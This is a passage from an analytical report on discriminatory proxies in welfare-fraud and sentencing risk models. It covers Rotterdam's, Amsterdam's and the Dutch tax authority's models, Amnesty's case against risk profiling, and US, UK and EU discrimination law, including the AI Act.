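| **Command of Dutch** | Everyone given poor Dutch, then good Dutch | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch |
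| **Language requirement** | Everyone marked as not having passed, then as having passed 720 days earlier | More than 1.5 times as likely if not passed |
| **Age** | Everyone given different ages | Average score between 0.45 and 0.56, highest for the young |
| **Gender** | Everyone made a woman, then a man | 1.25 times as likely for women |
| **Financial problems** | Real people with and without them | More than twice as likely with them |
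| **Several at once** | Everyone made a migrant mother, then a single Dutch man | More than 5 times as likely for the migrant mother |

About 20 of the features concerned language, the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists found. The model flagged Turkish speakers less often than average and people whose language the city had recorded as "0" more often. The city could not explain what that code meant. Rotterdam has since accepted that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migration background, although it points out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

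Caseworkers' judgements carried some of the same information. Caseworkers often rated people who had not passed the language requirement as unlikely to find work soon. They also wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch. When the journalists tested an invented migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score. A reviewer who read only the label "attitude" would probably worry about insulting comments and overlook the effect of missing ones.

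A different objection, based on the five D's, is that many of the model's features describe why people need welfare, and the model used them as grounds for suspicion. A count of days with financial problems expresses deprivation, and comments on attitude or appearance can easily express dysfunction.

### What the Rotterdam test could not show

The experiment measured what changes a score, but not whether the change is justified. If young people break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not calculate error rates for any group. The outcomes alone would not have settled whether the scores were justified, because some came from anonymous tips and from "theme" investigations of, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Inspecting some groups more than others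 distorts the records.

The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people). Age was by far the most influential feature, and the model's treatment of the youngest recipients was based on very few cases.

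The exact ratios might differ in practice because scores in the training data were higher than those of recipients generally. The top 10% of recipients would also be about 3,000 people, at least twice as many as the city investigated in a year. The journalists repeated the tests with other thresholds and with artificial records, and got mostly similar results. They tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021.

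The model was also not very effective. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random, a small improvement for a system that used 315 pieces of information about each person. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after changing the features four times without eliminating the bias. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

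### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's risk classification model used nationality directly, unlike Rotterdam's model, which used language as a proxy for migration background. From 2013, the tax authority's model scored working parents' applications for childcare allowance and sent those with high scores to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that the model included "non-Dutch nationality" as a criterion and learned to concentrate on lower-income households.

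The authority also kept records of parents' second nationalities. The Dutch data protection regulator found that tax inspectors should not have kept these records or used them to decide whom to investigate, as DutchNews reported in *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the regulator as calling the practice "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper".

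The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and many fell into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the model, because officials also selected parents in other ways and pursued repayments harshly regardless of how a parent had been selected.

The most useful official figures come from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which compared everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and in 2018. Its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, reports how many times "more often" each measure affected people of foreign origin. An English account published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, specifies that these figures are odds ratios.

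| How the authority treated parents | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected by the risk model** | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| **Selected because the allowance was high** | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| **Investigated under the CAF anti-fraud programme** | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| **Checked before the final award** | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| **Labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence** | 6.99 | 5.08 |

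The odds are the number of people selected for each person not selected. An odds ratio of 8.39 means roughly "eight times more often" only if selection was rare. If the model selected 1% of parents of Dutch origin, that ratio would mean it selected 7.8% of parents of foreign origin, nearly eight times the share. If it selected 20% of parents of Dutch origin, the same ratio would mean it selected 68% of parents of foreign origin, only 3.4 times the share.

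The second row shows that even a simple rule can use a proxy. The rule selected applications above a certain amount and did not use nationality. But the allowance covers a larger share of costs for parents with low incomes, so the amount can easily become a proxy for poverty and, through poverty, for origin. The last row shows that the disparity continued after selection, when the authority refused people with this label a repayment plan based on what they could afford.

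The government accepted much of this. In a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022), the junior finance minister wrote that people with low incomes, single people and people of other nationalities had been more likely to face a manual check, and repeated an earlier admission of institutional racism. The minister also questioned whether the Institute had taken enough account of who claims the allowance. The relative size of the groups cannot explain the ratios, because the Institute compared only recipients. But it did not adjust for income or family type, so its figures cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of poverty.

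The benefits agency has since developed a new selection model. In a May 2025 letter to parliament, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), then the responsible minister, said the model's criteria are effective and prevent the unfair selection of particular groups.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew about these failures when they developed Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker decides which applications look suspicious enough to send to an investigator. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did, and wanted investigators to find problems in a larger share of those cases.

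The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city chose 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode, and removed age after the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, objected. The developers used a type of model that shows how each feature contributes to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

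The city changed the features on the council's advice but went ahead with the model after the council told it to stop in March 2022. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

To test for bias, the city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people in the group. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for the first version of the model and calculated other measures from them.

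| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False positive share** (of everyone in the group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **False positive rate** (of those with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city measured wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants in each group, and the gap was fairly small, with non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications contained nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged at all. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applications were worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. The last row shows a disparity in the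 other direction, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Although the model left out nationality, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakens the connection between nationality and whether a case was worth investigating, so features that reveal nationality are less useful for predicting it.

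On the test data, the adjustment gave the two groups almost the same false positive share. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it presents such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

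Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, raised the separate problem that reweighting by nationality does not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women. A test that compares only two broad groups would not detect unfair treatment of these smaller groups.

### Why the pilot ended

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the errors fell on the opposite groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

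The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, Openresearch Amsterdam, states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which a direct comparison would require. The city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still listed greater accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

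"Inconclusive" may be a fair word for the bias results. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% relative difference would be about 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 points either way. The reversal could have been partly chance, but that possibility hardly justifies continuing when an agency has promised fair treatment.

The increase in investigations probably came from a threshold that suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

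The project's staff wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. Applications went back to caseworkers. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### France and Sweden

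Other countries have used similar systems for longer. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since 2010, and about 32 million people live in households that receive its benefits. According to Amnesty International, the characteristics that raise a score include low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent, and working while disabled. Most of these are forms of deprivation or disadvantage, and they are also reasons for claiming benefits.

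The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained earlier versions of the code in 2023. The following year it led a coalition, including Amnesty, that asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system. CNAF published the code for the current version in January 2026. The coalition had also obtained a 2025 internal CNAF study that, by the coalition's account, recognised the system's discriminatory effects. An admission by the agency would be stronger evidence than the code alone, because the code shows which features raise a score but not how often the score is wrong.

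In Sweden, journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that the Social Insurance Agency had used since at least 2013. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. After the journalists published their findings, the data protection authority opened an investigation and the agency shut the system down.

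### Is risk profiling discriminatory in itself?

Amnesty International concludes from such cases that better features and fairness tests cannot solve the problem. In a 2026 report, it calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration, whether the profile comes from a trained model or fixed rules, and even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and it wrote the report partly to supply arguments for people who challenge these systems. The report draws on 133 academic publications and Amnesty's earlier investigations.

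Past findings reflect whom agencies chose to inspect, and removing nationality or postcode leaves other proxies in place. Starting from these two problems, Amnesty concludes that a model will inevitably treat disadvantaged groups differently.

Amnesty International argues that nothing justifies this difference. Even a profile that works on average is wrong about many individuals, and it places people under suspicion for resembling past offenders rather than for their own conduct. Amnesty also rejects the usual evidence of effectiveness, that a system finds more violations than random selection would, because this does not show that the system reduces fraud. In its view, a higher detection rate cannot justify unequal treatment of marginalised groups.

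The audits support much of the first part. Rotterdam could not remove the bias by changing its model's features, and Amsterdam's model treated nationalities differently even though nationality was not a feature. But most of Amnesty's cases are systems that became known because they caused harm, so they cannot show what every such system does.

The word "inherently" is also stronger than the argument supports. Amnesty reaches its conclusion by weighing the harms of risk profiling against its benefits, and it calls the effectiveness of the practice debatable at best. The balance could change if an agency proved that its model reduced errors and if a flag led only to a polite request for a missing document. The objection to judging people by their resemblance to others would remain, but it is weaker when the consequence is small.

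### Random checks and human judgement

The main reply to Amnesty is that agencies have to choose somehow, and other methods also make mistakes. Rotterdam's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If 21% of recipients have broken a rule and the model is 50% better than chance, 1,000 checks would have these results:

| | Random selection | Rotterdam's model |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations found** | 210 | About 315 |
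| **Checks on people who broke no rule** | 790 | About 685 |
| **Who bears the needless checks** | Everyone who broke no rule has the same chance | People with certain features have a higher chance |

Under random selection, about 105 more blameless people would be investigated than under the model, but everyone would have the same chance of being chosen. The model made some groups several times as likely as others to be investigated. Which is worse depends partly on how intrusive the checks are and whether the extra violations the model finds are fraud or forgotten paperwork. Random selection only makes the choice of whom to check fair, and investigators may still treat some of the people selected worse than others.

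Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, the model the city piloted, objected that by ending the pilot the city was choosing to return to a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory, but did not see that as a reason to add a model.

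In the childcare scandal, the largest disparity in the Institute's figures came from the CAF programme, which followed up suspicions of organised fraud by targeting childcare providers. Its odds ratio was almost twice the risk model's. Investigating only after a concrete sign of fraud, as Amnesty would prefer, may therefore not be enough to protect a group that officials or neighbours are quicker to suspect.

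Rotterdam could have measured such problems because it already checked some recipients at random. But when it trained the model, it mixed the results of those checks with results from tips and themed investigations. If it had kept the random results separate, they could have provided the error rates that the journalists were unable to calculate.

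## How to judge whether using a proxy is wrongful or unlawful

A proxy test can show that a feature reveals race, and an audit can show that a model treats groups unequally, but neither finding proves that anyone has done wrong. In a segregated society, nearly every recorded fact about a person has some connection with race, so banning them all would leave a model with almost nothing to use. Philosophers, legal scholars and courts have proposed several ways to tell acceptable proxies from unacceptable ones, but these often conflict.

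Criminal history is a hard case for all of them. A criminal record reflects both what a person did and what the police noticed. Huda (2025), in *Digitalizing Discrimination*, calls criminal history a highly racialised variable because ethnic minorities come into contact with the justice system disproportionately often. Suppose a court has a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be re-arrested, and judges give longer sentences to people with high scores. The tool uses the number of earlier arrests and convictions the defendant has and whether a parent has a criminal record, but not race.

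### Is a perfect proxy as bad as using race?

Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider a combination of features that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so adding race to the model would change nobody's risk category. They call this a perfect proxy and ask whether sentencing people with it is as wrong as sentencing them by race. Their answer depends on why discrimination is wrong.

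One explanation is that it is unfair to treat people worse for something they cannot control. Nobody chooses their race or their parents' criminal record, but people have some control over whether they offend, so the court's use of convictions looks more defensible than its use of the parent's record. Arrests fall between the two because they also depend on what the police do. Another explanation is that it is unfair to judge people by a crude group trait when better information is available. On this view, machine learning is preferable to older checklists, whether or not the model uses race. Neither explanation clearly distinguishes using a perfect proxy from using race itself.

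If discrimination is wrong because of its results, using a perfect proxy for race is in some respects as bad as using race itself, because it produces the same scores and the same people receive longer sentences. Harms that depend on people's beliefs could differ. For example, a defendant who does not know that the tool tracks race may feel less humiliated. However, Davies and Douglas add that a democratic state should not judge people by methods the public cannot examine.

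Davies and Douglas also consider whether discrimination is wrong because of what it expresses, using an invented example. The people of Springfield hate everyone from the next town, Shelbyville, without knowing that Springfield is entirely White and Shelbyville entirely Black, or that racism drove Black families out of Springfield generations ago. Then they learn these facts and go on hating people from Shelbyville. "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" now expresses contempt for Black people, even when the speaker has not yet learned the facts. Davies and Douglas think that using a tool known to contain a perfect proxy for an oppressed race could be as disrespectful as using race, if nobody tries to reduce the tool's racial effects and members of that race reasonably see its use as a sign of indifference. The meaning is much less clear if Shelbyville is 55% Black and Springfield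 55% White.

On this view, criminal history alone is less objectionable than race, because many White people have records and many Black people do not. Combined with other features, it could come closer to being as objectionable as race.

Criminal history is a harder case than the example, in which Springfielders have no good reason to shun their neighbours. A judge has an obvious reason to look at a defendant's convictions, and most observers would take the judge to be responding to those. The argument is more convincing against a court that keeps using arrest counts after learning that local police arrested Black people without good cause. It also gives agencies an incentive not to test their models. The racial meaning depends partly on the proxy becoming known, so an agency that never tests would be less open to blame, unless it also had a duty to test.

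### Does using the feature deepen inequality?

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, start from theories that locate racism in social structures instead of individual intentions. They judge an algorithm by whether its use worsens or reduces existing racial inequality in a particular society, and they reject the idea that it is fair if some measure, such as an error rate, is equal across groups. Their argument is limited to race in the United States.

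A court could equalise its tool's false positive rates and still imprison more parents and wage-earners from neighbourhoods that have already lost many to prison. Kassam and Marino's approach would count that against the tool. On their approach, how a court uses a score also matters as much as the features used to produce it. Huda similarly argues that courts should not use risk scores to set sentences but could use them to assign people to services that reduce their risk. A Black defendant with an inflated score would then get extra help. That is attractive if the services are useful and voluntary, but compulsory drug treatment for someone who does not need it is still a punishment in practice.

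This approach requires a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence. Imprisoning more people from a poor neighbourhood harms their families, but it may also protect neighbours from violence, and a judge cannot work out which effect is larger in an individual case. The approach is also of little use to a White defendant who spends an extra year in prison because of a mistaken arrest record. That defendant has suffered a serious wrong even if racial inequality has not grown. Agencies can still use the question when they decide whether to adopt a tool and what should follow from a high score.

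### Does the feature predict for reasons other than group membership?

Many people would accept a proxy if it predicts the outcome for a reason independent of group membership. Weerts and colleagues discuss a version of this view by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features that predict because group membership itself affects the outcome. For example, an insurer might raise prices for people in a support group for Huntington's disease. Being in the support group predicts medical costs only because its members often carry the gene that causes the disease. A hiring model that scores applicants' vocabulary would not fit this definition if education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, even if the model disadvantages religious applicants. Vocabulary would then predict qualifications because of education, and its link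 with religion would be incidental.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) illustrates a statistical check for proxies. A bank finds that surname changes and the number of joint accounts predict loan defaults. When its statistician adds marital status to the model, those two features lose all their predictive power, because they had been standing in for divorce. The definition of a proxy that Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, amounts to much the same check.

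A criminal record would probably pass the statistical check, because it is likely to predict re-arrest even among people of the same race. But, like district in the earlier fraud example, it could pass solely because enforcement is uneven. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people of one race, 40% have offended before, and 40% will offend in future, whether or not they have offended before. The group lives in two parts of town that differ only in how closely the police watch them.

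| | Heavily patrolled streets | Other streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents** | 500 | 500 |
| **Share who offend in each period** | 40% | 40% |
| **Share of offenders whom police arrest** | 50% | 10% |
| **Residents with an earlier arrest** | 100 | 20 |
| **Chance of a later arrest** | 20% | 4% |

About 21 of the 120 people with an earlier arrest (17%) can expect a later one, compared with about 99 of the other 880 (11%). An earlier arrest therefore predicts a later one, even though it contains no information about future crime. If a second racial group behaves identically but has 800 of its 1,000 members in the heavily patrolled streets, it will have 168 people with records instead of 120. The record still predicts re-arrest within each group, so it passes the check, but the second group gets more of the long sentences.

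Prince and Schwarcz's causal version could lead to a different conclusion. If segregation is why the second group lives where police patrol most, race affects the chance of re-arrest, and part of the record's predictive power comes from race. Proving this requires evidence about housing and policing that a court's own files do not contain. Predicting convictions instead of arrests helps only somewhat. Huda considers conviction the more accurate measure of reoffending, but cites an evaluation which found that the accuracy of OASys, a British tool that predicts convictions, could still differ by race.

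### Four legal concepts

Lawyers divide discrimination along similar lines, according to whether the complaint concerns the reason for a decision or its effect.

| Concept | What a claimant must show | Can the organisation justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparate treatment** (US) | The organisation used the protected characteristic, or used a stand-in intentionally | Rarely |
| **Disparate impact** (US) | A neutral practice burdens one group substantially more | Yes, if it serves a legitimate need that a less harmful practice could not meet |
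| **Direct discrimination** (UK and EU) | Less favourable treatment on grounds of the characteristic, whatever the intent | Generally not |
| **Indirect discrimination** (UK and EU) | A neutral rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim |

The American and European terms differ on intent, even though they seem equivalent. This matters a great deal for models because developers rarely choose a feature in order to harm a group.

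### Disparate treatment and the meaning of a racial proxy

A defendant who challenged the court's tool in the United States would have to rely mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a claim of this kind has required proof of a discriminatory purpose, so showing that the tool uses a very strong proxy is not enough. Fagan cites *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a policy that favoured military veterans, although 98 to 99% of the veterans concerned were men. The claimant had to show that the state adopted the policy because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

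Strong proxies can still be evidence of discriminatory purpose. In *Williams v. Dart* (2020), nine Black defendants sued the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who had refused to release people after judges granted them bail. He had separately reviewed their charges, arrest histories and neighbourhoods. He held more than 80 people this way, about four in five of them Black. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed because neighbourhood was a plausible proxy for race in segregated Chicago, as was arrest history, given the city's alleged record of disproportionately arresting Black people. The court did not decide whether the sheriff had discriminated.

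*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the judges hesitated over pending charges, although evidence of racial disparities in charging is also plentiful. Other courts have set different limits. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race when it let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for certain trustees. The match was far from exact, because a White person with one such ancestor could vote and a Polynesian person without one could not. Yet when a Black woman lost a job offer because she would not cut off her locks, an appeals court rejected the discrimination claim. It reasoned that a hairstyle is not an immutable trait, and an arrest record is not immutable in that sense either.

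The article concludes that no formal property makes a feature a racial proxy. It adds that judges and census-takers once used such features to decide a person's race. In 1923, when only White people and people of African descent could become US citizens, the Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, was not White. The lower court had mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace in its question to the justices. In the late nineteenth century, census-takers classified people of mixed Native American and White descent partly by the community they lived in. If ancestry and residence helped to define race, a statistician cannot simply remove race from them and treat what is left as neutral.

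This is a serious objection to claims that a model is race-blind, but a weaker objection to testing a model for unequal effects. A court can compare people who now identify as Black with people who identify as White, however arbitrary the history of those categories, and find that arrest counts burden one group more. More practically, the article implies that developers should have to explain their choices. Many delete postcodes but keep other features just as closely connected with race. For arrest history, the explanation would depend on the place. The judges in *Williams* relied on allegations about Chicago's police, and another city's record might support a different conclusion.

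### Disparate impact and the least revealing tool

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, but it is available only where a statute or regulation provides for it. The main examples are employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and housing. An employer that rejects applicants with criminal records is therefore easier to challenge than a court that uses criminal records in sentencing.

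A traditional rule of thumb compares the groups' success rates and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning. If a record excludes 30% of Black applicants and 12% of White applicants, the success rates are 70% and 88%, and the ratio is 0.795, so the employer narrowly fails. It would have passed if the record had excluded 29% of Black applicants, which helps to explain why judges now treat the rule as arbitrary. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can respond by identifying a less harmful alternative. Such claims are hard to win. In *EEOC v. Freeman* (2013), a federal judge rejected a challenge to criminal and credit checks, calling it "a theory in search of facts to support it".

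Fagan proposes that if two tools achieve the same legitimate goal equally well, the organisation should use the one with less total proxy power, meaning the one whose features together stand in less closely for the protected group. If the tool with less proxy power is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could cap proxy power and accept the small loss of accuracy. Fagan would ban near-perfect substitutes for the protected group almost outright when the user knows about them. Claimants would have to find the better tool, provided that they could get the data to test it.

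For the court's tool, this would mean building one version that uses arrests and another that uses only convictions. If they predict equally well, the court should use whichever reveals less about race, probably the second. This comparison is much more concrete than a debate about social meaning, but it assumes that the target is worth predicting. If the target is re-arrest, the version with arrests may be more accurate because it better predicts where police patrol.

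The tool whose features reveal the least about group membership is also not always the least harmful. Davies and Douglas imagine a racial group that is poorer than average, which raises its recorded reoffending, but has strong family and community ties, which lower it. A tool that measures only poverty overstates the group's risk. Adding family ties would make the features reveal more about race but would reduce the racial gap in scores. Proxy power is a useful warning sign, but a court that minimised it without checking the results could choose the more harmful tool.

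### What changed after Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations (Executive Order 14281). An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so the order mainly changed what the government will do.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. Federal agencies wrote rules under Title VI that also barred unjustified unequal effects, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only the government has been able to enforce them. The Justice Department removed its rules in December 2025. *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department rescinded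 part of its rules in June 2026. The Education Department followed on 23 July. Ma (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* that officials had used the department's rule most notably against school discipline policies under which Black students were more likely to be suspended or expelled.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its new rule for credit on 22 April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July and expressly ended the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. As National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* explains, the rule still covers a neutral criterion that a lender designs or applies as a stand-in for a protected characteristic to favour or disadvantage a group. It is less certain whether the rule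 covers a lender that finds a proxy by accident and keeps it for profit.

On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor new legislation and binds only the EEOC. Rejected applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, which is now under review.

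Disparate-impact liability also still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep analyzing for disparate impact. Private claimants must now usually find statistics and pay for experts without help from a federal agency, which is a considerable obstacle when the model is secret.

### State rules on insurance and AI

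Some states have written rules specifically about models. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers that use outside consumer data, or algorithms based on such data. The use is unfair discrimination if the data correlate with race or another protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds their reasonable correlation with the insurer's losses and costs. This combines a proxy test with a test of effects, regardless of the insurer's intent. An insurer could still use a feature that reveals a protected characteristic if the price difference matched the difference in claims.

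Illinois has gone further on ZIP codes. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using them as a proxy for a protected group, and from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against such a group. Colorado's broader AI law, passed in 2024, is a less stable basis for a claim because legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Anyone relying on it should check for later amendments. None of these state rules would help a defendant challenge a sentence.

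### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

In the UK and the EU, a claimant can show direct discrimination without proving intent. Weerts and colleagues argue that this makes direct discrimination a promising way to challenge some models, and they propose two conditions. The model must contain a criterion with an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic, and that criterion must have a significant influence on the worse treatment. The standard example of such a link is between pregnancy and sex. Once a claimant meets both conditions, the organisation generally cannot defend itself by showing that the feature predicts well. The EU's Court of Justice took this position on sex itself in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it ruled out sex-based insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

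Deciding which links are inextricable is difficult. British judges look for an exact correspondence, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool was free for people who had reached state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore paid, while women of the same age swam free. The rule was direct sex discrimination, although it disadvantaged only some men.

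The EU court has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it accepted that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though the ban also applied to large political badges. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it refused to presume that a person's country of birth reveals their ethnic origin.

Criminal history would almost certainly fail the British test, because the court's tool also raises the scores of White people with records. It would probably fail the looser EU test too. Judges often ask whether the claimant would have been treated the same but for the characteristic, and few defendants could prove that they would have no record if they were White. A combination of arrests, district and surname might single out one ethnic group much more precisely. Weerts and colleagues accept that courts have not settled how many features a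 claimant may combine, and they warn developers not to treat their framework as a test that clears a model.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on a counterfactual some philosophers reject. If race shapes where people live, how police treat them and what work they can get, it is unclear what it means to change a person's race and leave the rest alone. Courts use the counterfactual anyway, and it works well enough for pregnancy or retirement ages. It is much less helpful for an arrest record shaped by many influences over twenty years.

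The use of criminal history fits indirect discrimination better. Public safety is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether using that history is a proportionate way to pursue it. An organisation that counts arrests would need to explain why convictions alone would not be enough. It would find it harder to justify using a parent's record.

Even this argument depends on the setting. The EU's main directive on racial equality covers work, education, social protection, and goods and services, but not sentencing. Separate EU rules on police data prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination based on race or other sensitive data. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies to most public functions, such as probation, but exempts judicial decisions.

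### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how developers build a system as well as what it does to people. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment are exempt if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool that uses a person's own convictions is more likely to meet this condition than one that uses a parent's criminal record.

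Other tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending are high-risk under the Act. Article 10 requires their developers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. For the court's tool, that should include examining how police patrols affected the arrest records. The 2024 text also removes one obstacle to proxy testing by letting developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

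These duties were due to apply to such tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a reviewer should check the date in the current text of the Act. Article 10 does not define a proxy or set a limit on acceptable bias. A developer could comply with it through careful documentation and still lose a discrimination case, or breach it and win one.

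### A demeaning label that changes no decision

Suppose the court's software displays "criminal family background" next to the name of every defendant whose parent has a record, but the label does not affect the score and judges ignore it. The label could still express contempt, so it could be wrongful under Davies and Douglas's social-meaning account. It might also be wrongful under Kassam and Marino's approach if such labels reinforced stereotypes. A test based on why a feature predicts the outcome would not apply, because the score does not use the label.

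Discrimination law mostly does not cover such a label, because a claimant normally has to show worse treatment or a worse outcome. There are exceptions for some kinds of communication, but none covers a label in a court file. The US Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, whether or not anyone is denied a home. US credit rules prohibit discouraging would-be applicants on a discriminatory basis, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed this protection in July 2026. Racist language at work can amount to harassment if it is severe or pervasive.

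European law leaves somewhat more room for claims about insult. Weerts and colleagues note that less favourable treatment can include verbal abuse, and suggest that it might include racist text from a language model. Under the Equality Act, unwanted conduct related to race can be harassment if it has the effect of violating a person's dignity. The EU directive has a similar rule but also requires a hostile or degrading environment. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The EU court took into account that the practice was offensive and stigmatising, but the meters were also almost impossible to read, so the case involved more than an insult.

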